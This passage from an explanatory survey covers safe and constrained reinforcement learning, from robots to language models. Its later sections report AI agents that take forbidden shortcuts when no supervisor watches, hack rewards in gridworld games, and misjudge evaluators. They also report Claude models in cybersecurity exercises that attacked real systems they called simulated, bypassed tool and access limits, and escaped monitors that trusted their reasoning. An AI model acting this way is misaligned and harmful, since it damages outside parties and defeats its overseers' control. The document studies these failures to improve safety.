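On eight simulated tasks, average costs stayed below the hidden limit of 25. A simpler method, also given neither the costs nor the limit, exceeded the limit on five tasks and used more labels on all eight. Low and colleagues also ran a small study in which a person labelled 100 runs of a simulated running robot each time an agent was trained. Their method prevented falls more often than the alternatives did. Both methods for labelling whole runs need examples of unsafe runs, so neither prevents accidents while the agent learns.

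### Constraints learned from safe demonstrations

An algorithm can learn constraints from safe demonstrations, without unsafe examples. In inverse constraint learning, an expert performs a task safely, and the algorithm looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. If the quickest route crosses a lawn but the expert always walks around it, the lawn is probably off limits.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm that learns a constraint from expert demonstrations recovers both the violations the expert had in mind and the irrecoverable states, from which a violation is inevitable. An expert who never hits a wall also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable. Forbidding the irrecoverable states as well as the violations therefore leaves the best policies unchanged, so demonstrations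 of those policies are consistent with either constraint.

The second step of the proof compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of visits. The score is infinite exactly where the learner goes and the expert never does. The theorem assumes that both behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them, which for the expert means every state outside the larger set. With few demonstrations, a safe state that the expert had no reason to visit also looks forbidden. And if one supposedly safe demonstration includes an unreported violation, the score there is finite and the violation looks permitted.

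The learned set depends on the expert's machine. The braking car from the earlier examples needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so its demonstrations make every shorter distance at that speed look forbidden. A car with brakes twice as strong could stop in 5 metres, but a constraint learned from the first car would still keep it 10 metres away at that speed. A lorry with brakes half as strong needs 20 metres. A filter that only checked whether the lorry was inside the learned set would allow it to be 12 metres away at that speed, when a crash was already certain. To rule out such states, the lorry's own planner would have to work backwards again from the learned set.

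Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The learned sets resembled the states from which a collision was unavoidable, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. For the more agile car, the set of such states was nearly the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may explain why the difference between the two went unnoticed. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that all of them avoid.

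Labels can make it easier to learn what is dangerous independently of the particular robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from a simple simulated robot, using only its readings of the surroundings, and then used that cost to train a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot did about as well as when it was trained with the true cost.

### When the agent knows that feedback is missing

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that know when feedback is missing, for example because a sensor records "no reading" instead of 0. A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor shows the agent either the true reward or nothing, but the reward counts even when the agent cannot see it. The monitor has its own states and actions, so an agent may be able to switch on a sensor,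 call a supervisor or move to a place with a camera, though doing so may carry a penalty. The paper discusses rewards, but a cost works the same way with the sign reversed.

An agent cannot solve some of these problems. If a corridor never has a working sensor, the agent cannot learn whether to use the corridor, however long it explores. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) call a problem solvable if one policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, and unsolvable otherwise. In a hopeless problem, any policy might be the best one, for example because the agent never sees a reward.

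For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues choose the policy that would be best if every reward the agent can never observe were as low as possible. An agent that follows this policy avoids actions whose rewards it can never observe, unless their other benefits outweigh the worst-case reward.

Suppose the moisture sensor gives readings only during the day, when 40 per cent of deliveries take place. The robot can observe the time, and the floor has a 10 per cent chance of being wet at any hour.

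| Cost assigned to a fast crossing without a reading | Limit on the assigned cost | Fast deliveries | Average reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | All | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.02 | All at night, half by day | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.05 | All by day, 1.7% at night | 7.64 | 0.041 |

The second row uses the earlier correction for a recording rate of 40 per cent. That correction worked when the sensor missed crossings at random, but here the robot goes fast whenever the sensor is off and still breaks the limit. Assuming the worst case restores the guarantee but lowers the reward by 0.36 points compared with a sensor that always works.

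An agent must also find out which readings it could get. Optimism, which drives exploration in DOPE and many other algorithms, can fail at this. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one far away, where the agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees no reward, has no reason to revise its estimate, and repeats the choice. Their method instead sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, even if that looks unprofitable, and does so less often as the agent gains experience.

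Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between episodes in which the agent looks for missing feedback and episodes in which it acts on what it knows. If it has tried a pair $n$ times without ever seeing the reward, the chance of seeing it on the next try could still be as high as

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta = 3$, which corresponds to 95 per cent, this is 26 per cent after 10 tries and 1 per cent after 300. The agent therefore gradually loses interest in places where feedback never appears.

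They prove that, with high probability, the agent is nearly as good as the pessimistic ideal on all but a limited number of steps. The limit on that number grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large for a sensor that works 5 per cent of the time as for one that always works. For a simpler problem, they prove that such a dependence is unavoidable. Their agent beat Parisi and colleagues' algorithm in 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it in the other five. The theorem does not make exploration safe, because the agent has to try an action to find out whether feedback appears.

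Pessimism can also be wasteful, because floors are probably about as wet at night as by day, and a learned model could fill in the missing readings. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot that received feedback in only one half of a room. The robot learned to water the plants in the other half almost as well, although the problem is formally unsolvable. But when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which the robot should not water, it watered them about as often as the other plants. In the delivery example, the model would make the same kind of mistake if cleaners mopped only at night.

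To reduce such errors, the researchers trained 500 models of the reward and planned for the worst case among a random sample of them. The models' predictions were similar for familiar plants but differed for unfamiliar ones, so the robot watered one unfamiliar plant only a fifth as often as before and continued to water ordinary plants. If all the models make the same wrong prediction, the robot will act on it without caution.

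All this work assumes a truthful monitor, which either shows the true reward or indicates that the reward is missing. The sensor that logs a missed wet crossing as 0 breaks this assumption, so none of these results apply to it.

### Evaluators who see less than the agent

Human evaluators can label events wrongly even when they are honest, because they see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study agents trained on people's comparisons between runs. In their model, an evaluator sees part of each run, forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Training then favours policies whose runs look good to the evaluator, and these may not be the policies that perform best.

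Let $G$ be the true return of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. The evaluator overestimates the run by $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ or underestimates it by $\max(0, G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same run always produces the same observations, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. Deceptive inflation means that it looks better and has a larger average overestimate. Overjustification means that it has a smaller average underestimate but a lower true return. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending a whole meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaving no time to plan the next step.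 Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, because both concern only the evaluator's errors and the returns.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator sees and believes helps in inferring the true returns, but it isn't always enough. If two outcomes look identical to an evaluator who considers them equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that one is worth 0 and the other 10. Lang and colleagues tested a correction for the evaluator's limited view in four small cases. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, and failed in the fourth because the feedback was too ambiguous. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

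The record becomes even less reliable when the agent's own actions affect it. A robot might take a route without sensors, or splash mud on its moisture sensor by driving fast. If the log then shows fewer wet crossings, an algorithm that limits recorded violations reinforces whatever caused the drop, just as it would for a real improvement. Counting every missing reading as a violation removes this incentive, but only if the system can detect missing readings.

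Otherwise the engineer needs a check that the agent cannot predict or influence, such as a person who inspects the floor after a random 5 per cent of deliveries. These inspections give an unbiased estimate of the true cost whatever the sensor shows. It takes about 144 inspections, spread over 2,880 deliveries, to distinguish a true cost of 0.1 from the limit of 0.05 by two standard errors. By then a robot that always goes fast will have crossed a wet floor about 288 times, twice the limit of 144.

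## Do these formulations carry over to language models and general-purpose AI agents?

Nobody has a complete list of the harm that a general-purpose agent could do. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) took up this problem in an early AI safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They discuss a cleaning robot that should try out different ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and call this the problem of safe exploration. Designers often solve it by hard-coding safe behavior, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

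### Scores that the agent cannot see

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned several safety problems into small grid games. In each game, the agent learns from a reward but never sees a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers really want.

| Game | What the agent observes | What only the hidden score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Island | Its distance from the water | Nothing, because the two scores agree |
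| Pushable box | Where the box is | A penalty for leaving the box where it cannot be moved back |
| Absent supervisor | Whether a supervisor is present | The punishment for a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching |
| Tomato watering | Whether the tomatoes look watered | Whether they are watered |

Of the four games, only the island game fits the earlier sections well, because the agent can observe how close it is to a violation. In the box game, the direct path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that this path earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour that leaves the box movable gets 43 on both. An agent that maximises reward takes the direct path. A constrained method would do the same, because the recorded cost of both paths is zero.

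In the supervisor game, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only in those episodes. As with the moisture sensor that works only by day, scaling up the recorded penalty does not help, because the agent can see when the supervisor is absent and take the shortcut only then.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents on the games. The agents learned to collect the visible reward but, as expected, did poorly on the hidden scores because they had no way to learn about them. Agents built on language models have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), such agents averaged a reward of 32.3 in the box game and a hidden score of 22.8. The original game deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, so a gap of 9.5 means the agents pushed the box into a corner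 in at least 90 per cent of episodes. In the supervisor game the gap was 13.5, which corresponds to an unpunished shortcut in 45 per cent of episodes, or about 90 per cent of those without a supervisor.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent receives part of the missing information through a one-bit danger signal. Its instructions never mention safety, so it has to work out the rule from experience. The paper also includes written scenarios with similar dangers, such as moving a database. The signal is a safety label like those in the last section, so a person or system still has to recognise the danger before sending the signal.

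### Penalties for changing the world

A penalty on side effects needs no such signal. Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for any change to its surroundings, on the grounds that people have mostly arranged the world as they like it and that an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. The agent then maximises the sum over steps of

$$r_t - \mu\,D(s_t, \tilde s_t),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the present state $s_t$ and a baseline state $\tilde s_t$, and $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. In the box game, a penalty of more than 2 points for an irreversible push is enough to make the detour better. Amodei and colleagues also mention giving the agent a limited budget of impact, which would turn the penalty into a constraint.

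The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent will resist every change, including those that other people make. If it is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, the designer must define "nothing", which is difficult for a robot carrying a heavy box. Leike and colleagues point out that, with this second baseline, an agent may also complete its task and then undo the result to match what would have happened without it. For example, a robot that puts out a fire would have a reason to light it again.

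Choosing a measure of difference is no easier, because the result depends on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan can count as either a constant part of the room or a constant change to it. Another proposal penalises an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured by how much information its actions carry about the future. This measure doesn't capture how large an effect is, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit.

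These penalties do not require anyone to label unsafe events, but the agent must observe everything it changes and predict what would have happened without its actions. If the robot knocks over a vase without seeing it fall, $D$ does not include the damage. The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike, so it discourages a robot from gluing a broken chair as well as from breaking one.

Later refinements of these measures include relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment. It described side effects as a large and unsolved problem, and said both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

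### Safe RLHF

With language models, constrained reinforcement learning came to apply to a much larger class of systems. Developers fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison has to account for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

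*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The state is the user's prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text. Paid annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or invasion of privacy. They also ranked replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model $R$ was trained on the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful replies get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

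Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every reply $y$ that the model could write. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the language model. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and $-3$ in the other two.

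Because costs can be negative, very harmless replies offset harmful ones. If every harmful reply has a cost of 5 and every harmless one a cost of $-5$, a limit of 0 on the average cost allows half of all replies to be harmful, and a limit of $-3$ allows 20 per cent. If harmless replies had a cost of $-10$ instead, the limit of $-3$ would allow about 47 per cent. Converting the limit into a maximum rate of harmful replies therefore requires knowing how the cost model's scores are distributed.

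Training alternates between the language model and a Lagrange multiplier, as in the primal-dual methods described earlier, but the multiplier changes by a factor instead of a fixed step:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d\right).$$

In the third round, the multiplier $\lambda$ started at 1, with $\alpha = 0.04$. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises by about 8 per cent in one update. If a long safe period has reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1, the same excess raises it by 0.8 per cent, so the penalty grows slowly when a previously safe model begins to exceed the limit.

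Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. On their test prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of its replies harmful. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45 per cent, and annotators also found the replies more helpful. Seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Current models are far more capable, so these numbers are out of date, but they show that the method can work when the cost model is only moderately accurate. The cost model classified 96 per cent of test replies correctly as safe or harmful in the first round and about 85 per cent in the later ones. Annotators agreed with one another on safety only 67 per cent of the time.

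### Stricter limits for language models

Much of the later work strengthens the guarantees for this constraint in ways familiar from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and bounds the probability that training returns a model that violates it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses policy oscillation and proves convergence for the last model rather than an average over training.

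Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with the whole distribution of costs. The new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost:

$$P_\pi(C > t) \le P_{\text{ref}}(C > t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the reference is the policy with a cost of 10 in every episode, the erratic policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten fails this test at every $t$ between 10 and 100, even though its average cost is the same. However, the constraint only limits risk relative to the reference. If the reference model writes a dangerous reply once in a thousand prompts, the new one may do so just as often.

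Safety during training matters less for a chatbot in a laboratory than for a car, but it still matters because people have to read what the chatbot writes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses yes-or-no safety judgments to estimate how far the model is from each limit, and acts on a pessimistic version of the estimate. With high probability, every model used in training stays within the limits, including the slightly altered copies used only to collect feedback. As with DOPE, the limits are on averages. The judgments may be noisy, but the estimates are right only if the judgments are unbiased.

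Other methods leave the language model unchanged and intervene while it generates text. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep the total cost of every reply within a budget. They include the remaining budget in the state, update it by the same rule that Sootla and colleagues used for robots, and search for a continuation that keeps it above zero. They also extend the earlier proof of almost-sure safety to language models. The proof requires costs that are never negative, unlike those of Safe RLHF, and a cost function that can score unfinished text.

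In experiments, 91.04 per cent of replies were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100 per cent with a model that had already gone through Safe RLHF. The theorem covers an ideal policy with an infinite penalty, while the working program uses a finite penalty and checks a limited number of continuations, so the first figure does not contradict it. Even a perfect search would not help with a reply that the cost function wrongly scores as zero, because the budget would remain full, as it does when the robot's sensor misses a wet crossing.

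Generating more candidate replies can make such errors worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common procedure that generates $N$ replies, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If 1 per cent of all replies are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than any safe reply, the procedure returns a harmful reply whenever the batch contains at least one of them. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^N$, which rises with $N$.

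| Replies written | Chance of returning a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The filter looks excellent on average, since it lets through one harmful reply in a hundred attempts. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance can still approach 1 as $N$ grows, however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are, if harmful replies are more common than safe ones among the very highest scores. Their remedy is to limit how strongly the procedure may favour any of the accepted replies. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted replies is harmful, the chance of returning a harmful one is then at most

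$$\kappa + \sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)},$$

where $K$ is 1 for a random choice and grows as the choice becomes more selective. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $K = 2$ the bound is 11 per cent, whatever the number of replies. Even a random choice leaves the original 1 per cent, because no rule for choosing among accepted replies can repair the filter.

### Why visible text does not make harm visible

A language model's state is the text, which is fully observable, and the effect of each action on that text is known exactly. The delivery robot lacked both advantages. But the harm happens outside the text, so the text alone may not show whether an action is safe. A command that erases a database is routine on a test copy but disastrous on the live system. A letter asking a bank to move money is fraudulent if it comes from anyone but the account holder, even though the wording may be identical to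 a legitimate request.

The problem is therefore partially observable. The text is the observation, and the hidden state includes who is reading and what the model's output can affect. If one person in 200 who asks for such a letter is a fraudster, the expected number of frauds per letter is at most 0.005. A limit of 0.01 on that expected number lets the model write every letter, while an almost-sure constraint forbids all of them, including the 199 honest ones in every 200. The robot had the same choice after a "dry" reading from a detector that misses some wet floors. A better cost model still cannot separate honest requests from fraudulent ones if it reads only the text.

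Human labels do not remove the difficulty, because the annotators for Safe RLHF judged a question and an answer and had to guess who might ask and what would follow. Careful annotators could guess differently. The method also covers only single exchanges, but harm can come from several replies that each seem harmless, or from an agent that acts on a false statement in its instructions. If the instructions describe a live database as a test copy, everything in the text supports the wrong conclusion.

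### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want advanced AI systems to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, that others can check. The shield for the hot-water tank has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the abstraction of the water level, its specification is the automaton of rules, and its proof is the solution of the game.

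Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because a test finds only the failures that somebody provokes. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Test results also carry over only if later use resembles the tests, and it does not if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that plain testing can support a numerical claim in stable conditions, and suggest that a car which drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

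The main objection concerns the first two components. As defined, the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and the specification must cover every harm that matters. The model for a water tank needs to include only a few pipes, but the model for an agent that writes software and uses the web must include much of society. If that model is incomplete, a proof based on it does not cover the effects it omits.

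Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be exact. It can over-approximate, meaning it includes everything that might happen and some things that cannot. Where nobody can write one adequate specification, a designer can use several, or a learned distribution over them, and can sometimes define harm for one particular setting. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every alternative also rests on strong assumptions.

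This reply works best for narrow tasks. The shield for the tank allows for a range of inflows and remains useful because that range is small. If a world model includes the possibility that any web request might injure somebody, the verifier will approve no web requests. Using several specifications helps when at least one of them covers the harm, but a harm that all of them omit is still permitted. The approach does force designers to write down their assumptions, so others can check them before anybody relies on the proof.

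### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents that tested such assumptions. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards included in the released versions, which is standard in such exercises.

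The exercises thus relied on a world model in which no action could reach a real system, and on isolation as the safety filter. That model was false, and the isolation was missing. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. A second assumption also failed in each case, though not always the same one.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Any rule based on beliefs assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and acts on them, and this model appears to have done neither reliably.

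An internal research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Much later, it recognised its mistake and stopped at once. Its observations were good enough to identify the true state, but it misread them. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued in most replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions never stated which systems were in bounds, so the specification was at fault as well as the model. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

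In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then attacked outside systems. Safety filters and cautious exploration methods assume that a safe action, such as an emergency stop, is always available. The incident took place in January, but Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company did not find it until August. Until then, any count of recorded violations would have put that run at zero. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

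Automatic monitoring does not fully solve this. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account is relying on a signal the agent can corrupt. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

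It is also hard to measure whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. The result therefore does not show what they would do in a real system that looked like a simulation.

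In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour with minimal effects, some of it on government websites. In one group of cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real sites. A news agency report, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), says one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Filling in a form is usually harmless, but these cases broke the assumption that an action that is safe on a practice page is safe on any page.

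In other cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. These cases undermine the assumption that a barrier works as a constraint. Restricting the requests that a tool accepts did not limit what the model could reach, and the model did not stop when it met a barrier.

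Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the isolation works, it protects outside systems regardless of what the model believes or whether anyone recognises the harm. However, Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to observe how the model behaves on the live web.
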